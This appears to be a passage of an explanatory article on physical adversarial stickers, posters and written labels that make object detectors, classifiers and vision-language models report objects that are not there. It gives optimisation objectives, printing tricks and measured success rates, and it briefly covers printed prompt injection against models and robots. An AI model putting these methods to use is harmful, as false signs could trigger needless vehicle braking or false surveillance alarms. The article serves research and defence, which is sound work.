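# Physical stickers that make image recognition models report objects that are not there (creation attacks)

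## What does it mean for a sticker to make a model see something that is not there?

A creation attack places a printed pattern in the real world to make a computer vision model report an object that does not exist. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They stuck copies of an abstract print on an office wall and a cupboard, filmed them, and ran the video through YOLO v2, a program that finds and labels objects in images. In some frames, YOLO v2 drew boxes around the stickers and labelled them stop signs. The team wanted the stickers to be inconspicuous enough for people to ignore.

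Stickers like these are a kind of adversarial example, an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. In the textbook version, described by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues in their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the attacker starts with an image x that a model f labels correctly and looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). That change may be too faint for anyone to notice. A sticker, often called a patch in research papers, is a small print on an existing surface. The attacker is instead limited to the part of the scene that the sticker covers, but can change the colours there with little or no restriction, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explains.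 A poster is a larger print that stands alone or covers a whole sign.

An attacker using a sticker controls only what is in front of the camera, while one who can edit the image file can set every pixel. What an attacker can do also depends on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they can inspect the target model, including its internal weights, so they can calculate how a small colour change at any point in the pattern would affect its output. The office-wall stickers were a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the pattern on one model and uses it on another, hoping that the two share a weakness. Many papers class this as a "black-box" attack; Guesmi and colleagues call it "grey-box". For commercial cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, treat transfer as the realistic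 case because manufacturers keep their models closed.

### How a detector arrives at a stop sign

An image classifier gives a whole image one or more labels without locating the objects in it. An object detector finds any number of objects and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a detector that does this in a single pass of one neural network. Redmon and Farhadi (2016) described its second version in *YOLO9000*.

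The network shrinks its input by a factor of 32 in each dimension, so an image 608 pixels square becomes a grid of 19 by 19 cells. For each cell, it predicts five boxes by adjusting five preset shapes to fit the image. Redmon and Farhadi found these shapes by clustering the labelled boxes in their training data. The network outputs 85 numbers for each box. Four give its position and size. One is the box confidence, an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. The other 80 are conditional class probabilities, one for each kind of object the model can recognise, including stop signs. Each estimates the probability that the object is of that kind, assuming the box contains one.

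With 361 cells and five boxes per cell, the network outputs 1,805 boxes for every image of this size, even for a photograph of a bare wall. When it reports no objects, all 1,805 boxes have scored too low to report. A creation attack therefore only has to raise the score of one of these boxes enough for the network to report it.

That score is the box confidence multiplied by the probability of the most likely class, and the detector drops any box whose score falls below its detection threshold. Suppose a sticker gives one box a confidence of 0.3 and a stop-sign probability of 0.6, for a score of 0.18. The detector reports a stop sign at the threshold of 0.1 that Eykholt and colleagues give for their experiments, but not at YOLO v2's default of 0.25. A lower threshold makes false objects easier to create and real ones harder to hide, so success rates from different papers are only comparable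 if the thresholds match.

Neighbouring boxes often cover the same object, and a final step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap heavily with it, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This doesn't protect against false objects, because a false box on a wall usually has no higher-scoring box overlapping it. Some newer detectors don't use this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes how YOLOv10 learns to produce a single matched prediction for each object, and a comparison of versions in *YOLO26* (2026) lists both YOLOv10 and YOLO26 as working without suppression.

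Faster R-CNN, another design that appears throughout this literature, works in two stages. A network first proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second stage labels each region, either as a type of object or as "background".

### Three errors and their many names

An attacker can make a detector report an object that is not there, miss one that is, or give a real object the wrong label. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must keep the stop-sign score of every box below the threshold. To relabel it, the attacker leaves the box confidence high and changes the class probabilities. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines relabelling as changing the class while the set of correct boxes stays the same. To create a sign, the attacker needs only one of the 1,805 boxes to exceed the threshold, but must raise both its confidence and its stop-sign probability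 in a place where the network would normally assign a low confidence.

The terms vary between papers. Eykholt and colleagues used "creation" and "disappearance" attacks, and mentioned relabelling as an alternative without naming it. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses "appearing" and "hiding", as do Wang and colleagues. *TOG* (2020), a set of digital attacks on detectors, introduced a third set of terms, which *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mostly follows.

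| Source | Reports an object that is not there | Misses an object that is there | Gives a real object the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | creation | disappearance | no name |
| Zhao and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | appearing | hiding | no name |
| *TOG* | object-fabrication | object-vanishing | object-mislabeling |
| Nguyen and colleagues | object fabrication | object vanishing | miscategorization |

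The plain terms are creation attack, disappearance attack and misclassification attack, but the categories used in papers do not match these terms exactly. Nguyen and colleagues count redundant boxes around real objects as fabrication, although this differs from detecting a sign on a bare wall. Wang and colleagues use posters that replace or imitate the whole face of a traffic sign for appearing attacks. If such a poster covers a real sign of another kind, the result could also be called a misclassification.

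A sticker is always a real object, a piece of printed paper, so a creation attack in the 2018 sense of the term requires the model's report to differ from what a person would say about the same surface. A photograph of a stop sign taped to a wall will also set off many detectors, but most people would find that mistake understandable.

### Why a pattern has to survive the camera

A pattern that works as an image file can fail once someone prints and films it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and sunlight and shadow change the colours further. As the camera moves, the print changes size and angle in the frame. Fine detail disappears with distance, and the camera adds noise.

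In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues measured how distance affects such attacks. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the images so that YOLO would miss the signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those from one of the stronger attacks. At a metre and a half, the attack made almost no difference (28% and 27%), though this comparison is less telling because YOLO was also doing badly on the unaltered prints by then. A coarser pattern, made against a sign classifier, had more effect at a metre and a half than at half a metre. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, and that a car driving towards a sign would identify it correctly in most frames.

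Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier had labelled one such example, a picture of a cat, as a desktop computer, but enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 restored the right label. An attacker can prepare for such changes, however, with a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) named expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

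The attacker optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, after first choosing a range of conditions such as sizes, angles, positions and brightness. At each step, a computer draws random conditions from that range, applies them to the current pattern, runs the model on the resulting images and works out which small colour changes would improve the average result. It then makes those changes and repeats the process with new conditions. A detail that works only at one exact distance adds little to the average, so the optimisation tends to favour features that work across the range. The same method can account for printing errors. Athalye and colleagues added random shifts in each colour channel so that the pattern would still work if the printer got the colours wrong.

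One test used a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times, and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

The wider the range of conditions a pattern must work under, the larger the change it generally needs, and it is not guaranteed to work outside that range. The larger change is a serious constraint for someone who wants a turtle to keep looking like a turtle. It matters less for a sticker on a bare wall, which has no original appearance to preserve, though the sticker may still have to look harmless.

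A sticker meant to fool a detector has to work across a wider range of conditions. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed when the object moved from its original place in the image. As an object moves across the frame, different grid cells, which use different network weights, become responsible for detecting it, and the detector also uses the object's surroundings. The team therefore placed and rotated the object at random during optimisation. Simulated views remain standard practice. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, formulates the problem in terms of a patch under varying scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination.

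### The 2017 dispute over detectors

Athalye's cat and turtle fooled classifiers but left open whether detectors could be fooled too. That same summer, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues put posters and stickers on stop signs that made road-sign classifiers misread them. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from that work. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*).

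Lu and colleagues argued that the classifiers were easier to fool because Evtimov's team had cropped each image to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. A close crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant, and at such a low resolution an attacker needs to alter few pixels. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are imprecise, so a pattern would have to keep working as the box shifted. Lu's team wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that patterns able to fool detectors existed, and that finding one, or proving that none could exist, was an important technical challenge.

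The evidence came in December 2017, partly from the doubters. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a stop-sign pattern over video frames from a camera approaching real signs. The pattern fooled Faster R-CNN in digital tests and also fooled YOLO, but it required large, obvious changes to the sign. Of three printed versions, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, did better, perhaps partly because it contrasted poorly with a tree behind it. The same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign could make YOLO v2 miss it for most of a short video. According to the team's blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), the detector found the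 sign only when the camera was three or four feet away. In April 2018, *ShapeShifter* (2018) described another physical attack on Faster R-CNN, again using patterns that a person would probably notice.

Lu and colleagues were right that the patterns of mid-2017 did not work on detectors, but patterns that did work appeared within months. Every printed sign in the exchange was a stop sign to begin with, and the attacks tried to make a detector miss it or mislabel it. The exchange showed that physical attacks on detectors were possible, but left open how well anyone could make a detector report a sign where there was none.

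### What an attacker might want from a false object

The most obvious use of a creation attack is to make a vehicle brake for no reason. Wang and colleagues list unexpected emergency braking among the hazards of attacks on sign recognition, and a false stop sign could cause it. In surveillance, an attack could make a camera report people in an empty yard, sending guards out for nothing. After enough false alarms, the guards may stop responding.

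Eykholt and colleagues suggested a less targeted use of stickers, a denial-of-service attack that makes a road-sign detector report so many false signs that its output becomes useless. No single false sign would need to be convincing for long. Nguyen and colleagues describe work on a related attack that slows the detector down. The attacker fabricates so many boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long for a system that must respond in real time. Detectors without that step do not have this weakness.

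*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether attackers would bother putting adversarial stickers on real stop signs, since covering a sign with a bag or knocking it down takes far less effort and expertise. The same objection applies to creation attacks. Someone who wants cars to stop can put up a replica stop sign, which requires no knowledge of any model and should work on all of them. Passers-by would not recognise an abstract sticker as a sign and take it down, so the reason to worry about such stickers is largely that they look innocuous. The paper also notes that self-driving cars must already cope with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. Being able to ignore those signs safely is at least part of what a car needs to ignore a stop sign on a wall.

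## Can a sticker do this to an image classifier, or only to a detector?

A sticker can also make an image classifier report an object that is not there, but most classifiers output only one label, so the false label replaces the correct one. If a sticker makes such a classifier label a photograph of a banana "toaster", that error is both a creation and a misclassification. A detector scores each box separately, so it can report a false stop sign on a wall and still report the pedestrian standing next to it.

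Some classifiers, however, make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, and newer models describe a scene in sentences. Both kinds can report an extra object while still reporting the real ones.

### Labels that compete and labels that do not

Whether labels compete depends on the last step of the network. The earlier layers give every label i a raw score, z_i, which can be any number and which researchers call a logit. A single-label classifier usually turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

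p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, so one label's probability can rise only if others fall. A multi-label classifier typically uses the sigmoid function instead, p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i)). Each probability then depends only on that label's score, and the classifier reports every label whose probability is above a threshold, often 0.5.

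Suppose a photograph shows a banana and a notebook, and the raw scores are 4 for banana, 1 for notebook and −3 for toaster. A weak sticker raises the toaster score to 2, and a strong one raises it to 7. For simplicity, neither sticker changes the other two scores.

| | Softmax: banana | Softmax: notebook | Softmax: toaster | Sigmoid: banana | Sigmoid: notebook | Sigmoid: toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
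| No sticker | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 73% | 5% |
| Weak sticker | 84% | 4% | 11% | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Strong sticker | 5% | 0.2% | 95% | 98% | 73% | 99.9% |

With softmax, the strong sticker cuts the banana from 95% to 5%, even though the banana's raw score is unchanged. With sigmoid outputs, the banana and the notebook stay on the list and the toaster is added. The weak sticker also adds a toaster to the multi-label list, where a raw score above 0 is enough, but the single-label classifier still outputs "banana" because the toaster would have to beat the banana's score of 4. On a photograph of a bare wall, where no label is likely to score highly, the weak sticker might be enough to make both classifiers report a toaster.

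Real labels are less independent than this because they draw on the same internal features of the network. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier that gave separate probabilities for 20 kinds of object. They took 100 photographs without a sheep and searched for small pixel changes that would add the "sheep" label and leave the other 19 labels unchanged. One method succeeded on 92 photographs and changed only about 0.3% of the other labels.

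The same method removed "person" from 93 of 100 photographs, with slightly smaller changes to the pixels. Adding an object was about as easy as removing one, although the comparison is imperfect because "sheep" was the rarest label in the data and "person" the most common. A second method tried to move the target label up or down the ranking and ignored the threshold. It removed "person" from all 100 photographs but added "sheep" to only 85 photographs, because a label can rank first and still score below the 0.5 threshold.

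Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, tried to make classifiers report every label at once. One classifier reported all 20 kinds of object in every photograph they attacked. A second classifier, trained on the same photographs, did so for 45% of images under their best method. Both teams changed pixels all over the image file. Their results show that multi-label classifiers can report absent objects, but not whether a small printed sticker could make them do so.

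### Confident labels for meaningless images

A creation attack needs a pattern that people would not mistake for the object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found many such patterns for AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

A program produced the images by a process modelled on evolution. It changed an image at random and showed it to the classifier. If the image scored higher for some category than any earlier image had, the program kept it as the best for that category. It then made further random changes to the best images. When the program changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across categories was 21.59%, though images for 45 categories reached 99% or more. A second version built images from simple mathematical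 functions, which produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds, its median confidence was 88.11%, about what the classifier gives to natural photographs.

People would not have recognised these images, but many made some sense to anyone who knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune concluded that, to be given a label, an image needs only the features that distinguish that category from the others, not a whole object. Many images repeated the same feature, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. This helps explain why a network classifies an abstract print as a stop sign, since a few cues in the right colours may be enough.

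Cats and dogs were harder to fake. One proposed explanation was that ImageNet has so many pictures of them that the network had learned them better. The other was that the classes include dozens of dog breeds, so dog-like features raise the scores of several breeds at once and softmax splits the probability among them.

AlexNet had no label for "nothing", so it had to give each of these images some other label. It could have done so with low confidence, so its high confidence was surprising. The images were also files that filled the whole frame, and nobody had printed them or put them in a scene with real objects.

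### The toaster sticker

Three years later, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed sticker that could sit in a corner of a scene and determine the label of the whole photograph. They looked for the patch that solves

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch and ŷ is the target label, such as "toaster". The operator A rotates or resizes the patch according to t and pastes it into photograph x at location l. Pr is the probability that the classifier then gives the target label. E is the average over randomly drawn photographs, locations and transformations.

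This is expectation over transformation with the background added to the list of things that vary. The patch does not depend on any particular scene, so an attacker can make it without knowing where it will go. Because the objective uses the logarithm of the probability, going from 0.01 to 0.02 improves it as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8, which strongly pushes the optimisation to improve the views where the patch is still failing.

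Brown and colleagues measured the effect of size by pasting patches of each size at random positions on 400 test images. They compared a patch made for a single network, a patch made for five networks together, and a transfer attack made on four networks and tested on a fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. Larger patches worked more often, and all the optimised patches did much better than the toaster picture. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* repeated the comparison in 2019 with ten randomly chosen target labels and also found that optimised stickers did better than a large picture of the target object.

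The team printed the patch as a sticker on a standard colour printer. A classifier called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team demonstrated this white-box attack but did not measure its success rate over many printed scenes. The sticker also worked on a phone app whose model they had not used to make the patch, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have made it weaker.

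Brown and colleagues attributed their sticker's success to classifiers being trained with one label per image. A training photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to find the most conspicuous item. Their sticker was more conspicuous to the network than any real object in the scene. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker was, without changing its results for the rest of the image. DPatch, a sticker designed for detectors, soon followed.

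### Logos and blank signs read as traffic signs

A road-sign classifier in a car falls between these two cases. It picks one label for each crop of the image, but the car's software can discard a low-confidence label and report nothing. An attacker therefore has to make the label they want score above the confidence threshold as well as above the other labels.

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a system of this kind in *DARTS* (2018). Its first stage detected circles in each video frame, and its second stage shrank each circle to 32 by 32 pixels and classified it as one of 43 traffic signs. The first stage detected ordinary company logos, but the classifier labelled them with low confidence, and the labels changed with the viewing angle. Plain coloured discs sometimes got high confidence, but their labels changed too. The team wanted logos and discs that would get the same chosen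 label, with high confidence, in frame after frame.

They searched for a change δ that minimises

c · (average of F over B altered copies) + max(‖δ‖, L)

The copies differ in brightness, perspective and size. F is the highest raw score of any other label minus the raw score of the target, but it stops falling once the target leads by K. A larger K makes the optimisation produce a bigger lead, and so higher confidence. The second term keeps the change small, but does not reward shrinking it below L, because very faint changes disappear in printing. The constant c balances the two terms. For logos, the team kept the change small so that the logo still looked normal. On the blank discs, they allowed any colours inside a fixed outline, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!".

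In digital tests, the classifier gave the intended label to 86% of 140 altered logos, and to 65% of copies under simulated changes of view. The team then chose two logos and two custom discs that had done well in simulation and printed them as 30-inch posters. They put the posters on a roadside pole and drove towards them at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away. The system classified the logos as the intended traffic sign in 52.5% of the frames that counted, and the discs in 96.5%.

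Those percentages leave out frames in which the first stage found no circle, so they overstate how often the whole system reported a false sign. The transfer results depend even more on which examples are counted. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the same videos through a second classifier, the better of the two discs succeeded in 97.7% of frames. Only 3.3% of all their digital examples of that type transferred. An attacker who can try many designs and keep the best might still do well, but a typical design would fail.

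Whether this counts as a creation attack depends on how the term is defined. The circle detector correctly found a circle, but the classifier then labelled a round advertisement as a traffic sign. A car would receive a report of a speed limit or a turning restriction that nobody had put up, so for the car the result is the same as with a sticker on a wall.

### Optimised patterns against models that answer in words

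A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text. An image encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a language model uses them to write the answer one piece at a time. Softmax still applies at each step, but it divides probability among possible next words rather than object classes. The full answer can mention a pedestrian, a parked van and a stop sign, so an attacker can in principle add an object without removing any.

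Few attacks try only to make these models report an object that is not there. According to *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), attacks on them generally aim to break their predictions and often disrupt the meaning of the whole image. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make general-purpose models report a stop sign in street scenes that had none.

They used 992 photographs taken from cars, after removing any that already contained a stop sign. In each one they altered an area of about 120 by 120 pixels, or 1% of the image. Since they could not inspect most of the target models, they made the patterns on three versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. For each scene, a computer adjusted the pattern until CLIP's features for the street scene came closer to its features for a picture of a stop sign. Roughly, the quantity it minimised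 was

(1 − similarity of the whole-image features) + η · (1 − similarity of the local features)

summed over the three encoders, where η weights the second part. The hope was that other models would use similar features and make the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues then asked each model to describe the main object likely to influence the car's next decision. This makes the task partly like single-label classification, because the model has to choose the false sign over the real cars and pedestrians. An answer that mentioned a stop sign in passing might not have counted. GPT-4o, also one of the attacked models, judged whether each answer matched the target.

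No model gave a matching answer on the unaltered photographs. Among the models in the table below, the digital patterns succeeded most often on GPT-4o (40.3%) and least often on Claude Sonnet 4 (14.5%). Two older kinds of patch, adapted to the same task, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-4o. In a smaller test on 100 images, enlarging the patch from 90 to 150 pixels across raised the success rate from 33% to 42% on GPT-4o, but only from 13% to 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.

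The team also printed patterns for ten real street scenes and photographed them with a phone. When designing these patterns, they simulated changes of view and penalised colours that print badly as well.

| Model | Digital patterns, 992 scenes | Digital patterns, 10 real scenes | Printed patterns, same 10 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 37.2% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 2 | 1 |
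| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4% | 3 | 2 |

Printing roughly halved the number of successes, from 15 to 8 out of 40 attempts. With only ten scenes per model, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%, so the table cannot rank the models on printed patterns. It does show that an attacker without access to a general-purpose model can use a printed pattern to make it report a stop sign that is not there. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these rates may not apply to them.

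This attack is less general than the toaster sticker, which worked against any background. The computer optimised the pattern for a photograph of a particular scene, so the attacker needs to know roughly what the camera will see. Guo and colleagues also observed that their patterns had come to partly resemble the target object. The more a pattern looks like a stop sign, the closer the model's mistake is to one a person might make at a glance.

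The false sign also affected the models' driving advice. In a separate digital test, Guo and colleagues asked the models what the car should do next and offered five options, including braking. They counted a success only if the model chose an action explicitly because of the stop sign. GPT-4o did so in 37.4% of cases, almost as often as it had described the sign in the first test.

A classifier can report an absent object even when the attacker didn't choose one. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared images designed only to move the features away from those of the correct category. In its examples, CLIP labelled people "person" with at least 96% confidence without the patch, and "zebra", "elephant" or "frisbee" with it, sometimes with over 90% confidence. CLIP was choosing from a fixed list of labels, so when "person" no longer scored highest,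 another label had to. The "zebra" label was therefore a side effect of hiding a person, and is little evidence of how hard it would be to add a zebra on purpose.

### Words that a model reads

All the patterns so far came from optimisation. With models that can recognise written words, an attacker can skip that step and write the object's name instead. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When they stuck handwritten labels on household objects, CLIP often changed its answer. In the best-known example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduced, CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

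The team wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model ranked the intended label first. "Trash" made the model label photographs as waste containers 95.4% of the time while changing 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced the label "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, and the dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The most successful attack reached 97%. The team had searched for words that worked well and added the text digitally, so these are not rates for an arbitrary word on real paper.

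These attacks also replaced one label with another. In one example, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7% on a picture of a chihuahua, and "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. As in the banana example, the probabilities of all the labels had to add up to a fixed total.

*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, notes that the new attack, unlike the toaster sticker, needs only pen and paper. It also needs no knowledge of the model's weights. But it works only on models that connect written words with objects, whereas an optimised pattern may work on a model that cannot read. Passers-by can also read the word, while they may not know what an optimised pattern is for.

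Later models read text much better than the 2021 version of CLIP, but misleading words still reduce their accuracy. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten words beside them. Accuracy dropped by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests text stickers on household robots. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with larger language components were less vulnerable, even though they understood the text better, so a model can apparently read a word without taking it as a description of the object behind it. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting, which makes the 2021 percentages somewhat more believable as a guide to paper labels.

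The words can also blend into their surroundings. *SceneTAP* (2024) uses a language model to plan what misleading text to add to a scene and where it would look natural. Its tests include four cases with text printed and placed in a real setting. The planning helped most with open-ended questions, because when there are only two possible answers, the attacker already knows which wrong one to aim for. Open-ended questions are also closer to a creation attack, since the model has to name the absent object without being given it as an option.

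More recent work uses printed text to give models instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, placed written instructions on objects and tested ten models in simulated and real settings, with success rates of up to 98%. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs against drone, driving and tracking systems and against a real robotic vehicle. Neither attack requires the model to report an object that is not there. A robot that obeys a printed order to stop may have described everything in front of it correctly, including the paper, so the 98% success rate is weak evidence about how often printed text makes a model report nonexistent objects.

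## How is a sticker optimised to make a detector report a new object?

A computer optimises a sticker by adjusting its colours to minimise a loss function, a formula that measures how far the detector's output is from what the attacker wants. The loss function largely determines whether the result is a creation attack or a disappearance attack.

Eykholt and colleagues made their 2018 stickers by adapting Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method they had built to make road-sign classifiers misread real signs.

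### RP2, the method for classifiers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, began with a single photograph x and looked for the change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that shrinks as the classifier's output approaches that label. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the constant λ sets how heavily size counts. A pattern found this way only has to work on one photograph, and it may spread across the whole image, including the sky behind the sign. The full RP2 objective deals with both problems, and with printing:

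λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the colours and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M limits the changes to the sticker. The team shaped the mask to look like graffiti and found that its position affected how well the attack worked. To choose the position, they first ran the optimisation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing only a few pixels. The changes concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive, so the team put the stickers there and optimised the colours again.

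NPS is a non-printability score, which the team took from earlier work on printed glasses frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the computer multiplies together the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds nothing to the score, because one of its distances is 0.

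The last term is a version of expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, but RP2 also uses real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, because simulation can miss physical effects. The function Tᵢ transforms the pattern to match the sign in photograph i, for example by tilting it if the sign is tilted. With black and white stickers made this way, a classifier gave a real stop sign the intended wrong label in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car.

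### Changes for a detector

For detectors, Eykholt and colleagues added random movement and rotation synthetically so that they could apply the same changes to the pattern. With a photograph of a rotated sign, they would first have had to estimate how the sign had turned. The creation attack has no sign to follow, so they moved the mask itself, which placed the sticker at arbitrary positions in the scene.

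The team also replaced the size penalty ‖M·δ‖, which had produced very pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away. The new penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = sum over all pixels of |difference from the next pixel down| + |difference from the next pixel across|

In a checkerboard of four by four pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, all 24 neighbouring pairs differ, so the total variation is 24. If the left half is black and the right half is white instead, only four pairs differ and the total variation is 4. Both squares have eight white pixels, so the old penalty is the same for both. A penalty on total variation favours the second square, whose large blocks of colour are easier for a distant camera to resolve.

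The loss J also had to change. RP2 compared one list of label probabilities with the list the attacker wanted, but YOLO v2 gives a separate list for each of its 1,805 boxes. For the disappearance attack, the team used

J_d = the maximum, over all cells s and boxes b, of P(s, b, stop sign)

P is the stop-sign probability in one box, so J_d is the highest stop-sign probability in any box. As the computer lowers it, another box may become the highest, and the computer then lowers that box's probability. The attack succeeds once every box is below the detection threshold. The detector applies this threshold to the box confidence multiplied by the class probability. Lowering the class probability is enough because box confidence cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the class probability.

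### A creation formula that does not match its description

For the creation attack, Eykholt and colleagues describe a loss that works in two stages. The computer first raises the box confidence until it passes a threshold τ, which they set to 0.2. It then stops working on box confidence and raises the probability of the target class, in this case "stop sign". The formula they give is

object = P_box(s, b) > τ

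J_c = object + (1 − object) · P(s, b, stop sign)

P_box is the box confidence. The first line is a comparison, so "object" is 1 if P_box is above 0.2 and 0 otherwise. With those values, the second line describes a different procedure from the prose.

| | Box confidence at or below 0.2 | Box confidence above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the prose describes | Raise the box confidence | Raise the stop-sign probability |
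| What the formula gives | J_c equals the stop-sign probability | J_c equals 1, whatever the pattern |

Read literally, the formula is constant once the box confidence passes the threshold, which is when work on the class should begin according to the paper's description. Below the threshold, the formula depends on the class probability and does not directly reward raising the box confidence. The conference paper by Eykholt and colleagues has the same formula and description as the extended version.

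The formula also does not specify which of the 1,805 boxes s and b refer to. The method minimises its overall objective, but a creation attack needs to increase these probabilities. Both versions write out the overall objective only for the disappearance attack.

An objective that does what the prose describes would be to maximise, on average over the simulated scenes, the highest value that any box reaches for

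min(P_box, 0.2) + object · P(stop sign)

This formula is a reconstruction and appears in neither version of the paper. Using the box with the highest value is an assumption based on the disappearance loss. While the box confidence is below 0.2, "object" is 0 and only the confidence affects the total. Above 0.2, the first term stays fixed and the total depends on the stop-sign probability instead. If the confidence later falls below 0.2, the second term disappears, the total drops, and the computer has to raise the confidence again. Because the computer minimises the overall objective, the attacker would put a minus sign in front of this formula, then add the total variation and printability penalties.

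The stickers made YOLO v2 report stop signs in some frames, so the team's code presumably matched the written description more closely than the formula.

### What the thresholds mean for the result

A box with a confidence of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which just reaches the threshold in these experiments but is below YOLO v2's default of 0.25. Raising the stop-sign probability to 1 would increase the score to only 0.2, so the detector would still report nothing at the default threshold. With a stop-sign probability of 0.5, the box confidence would have to reach 0.5 to meet that threshold.

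A pattern that only just meets the goals of both stages would therefore fail at the default threshold. The box confidence may keep rising during the second stage, because features that make a region look more like a stop sign probably also make it look more like an object, but the loss does not require this. An attacker expecting the default threshold would need to set τ above 0.25, preferably well above.

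Eykholt and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.25 when they first tested disappearance stickers on YOLO v2 in December 2017. The 2018 tests used a lower threshold, which favoured creation, but the creation stickers still did worse than the disappearance stickers. The gap would probably have been wider at the default threshold.

### One box against 1,805

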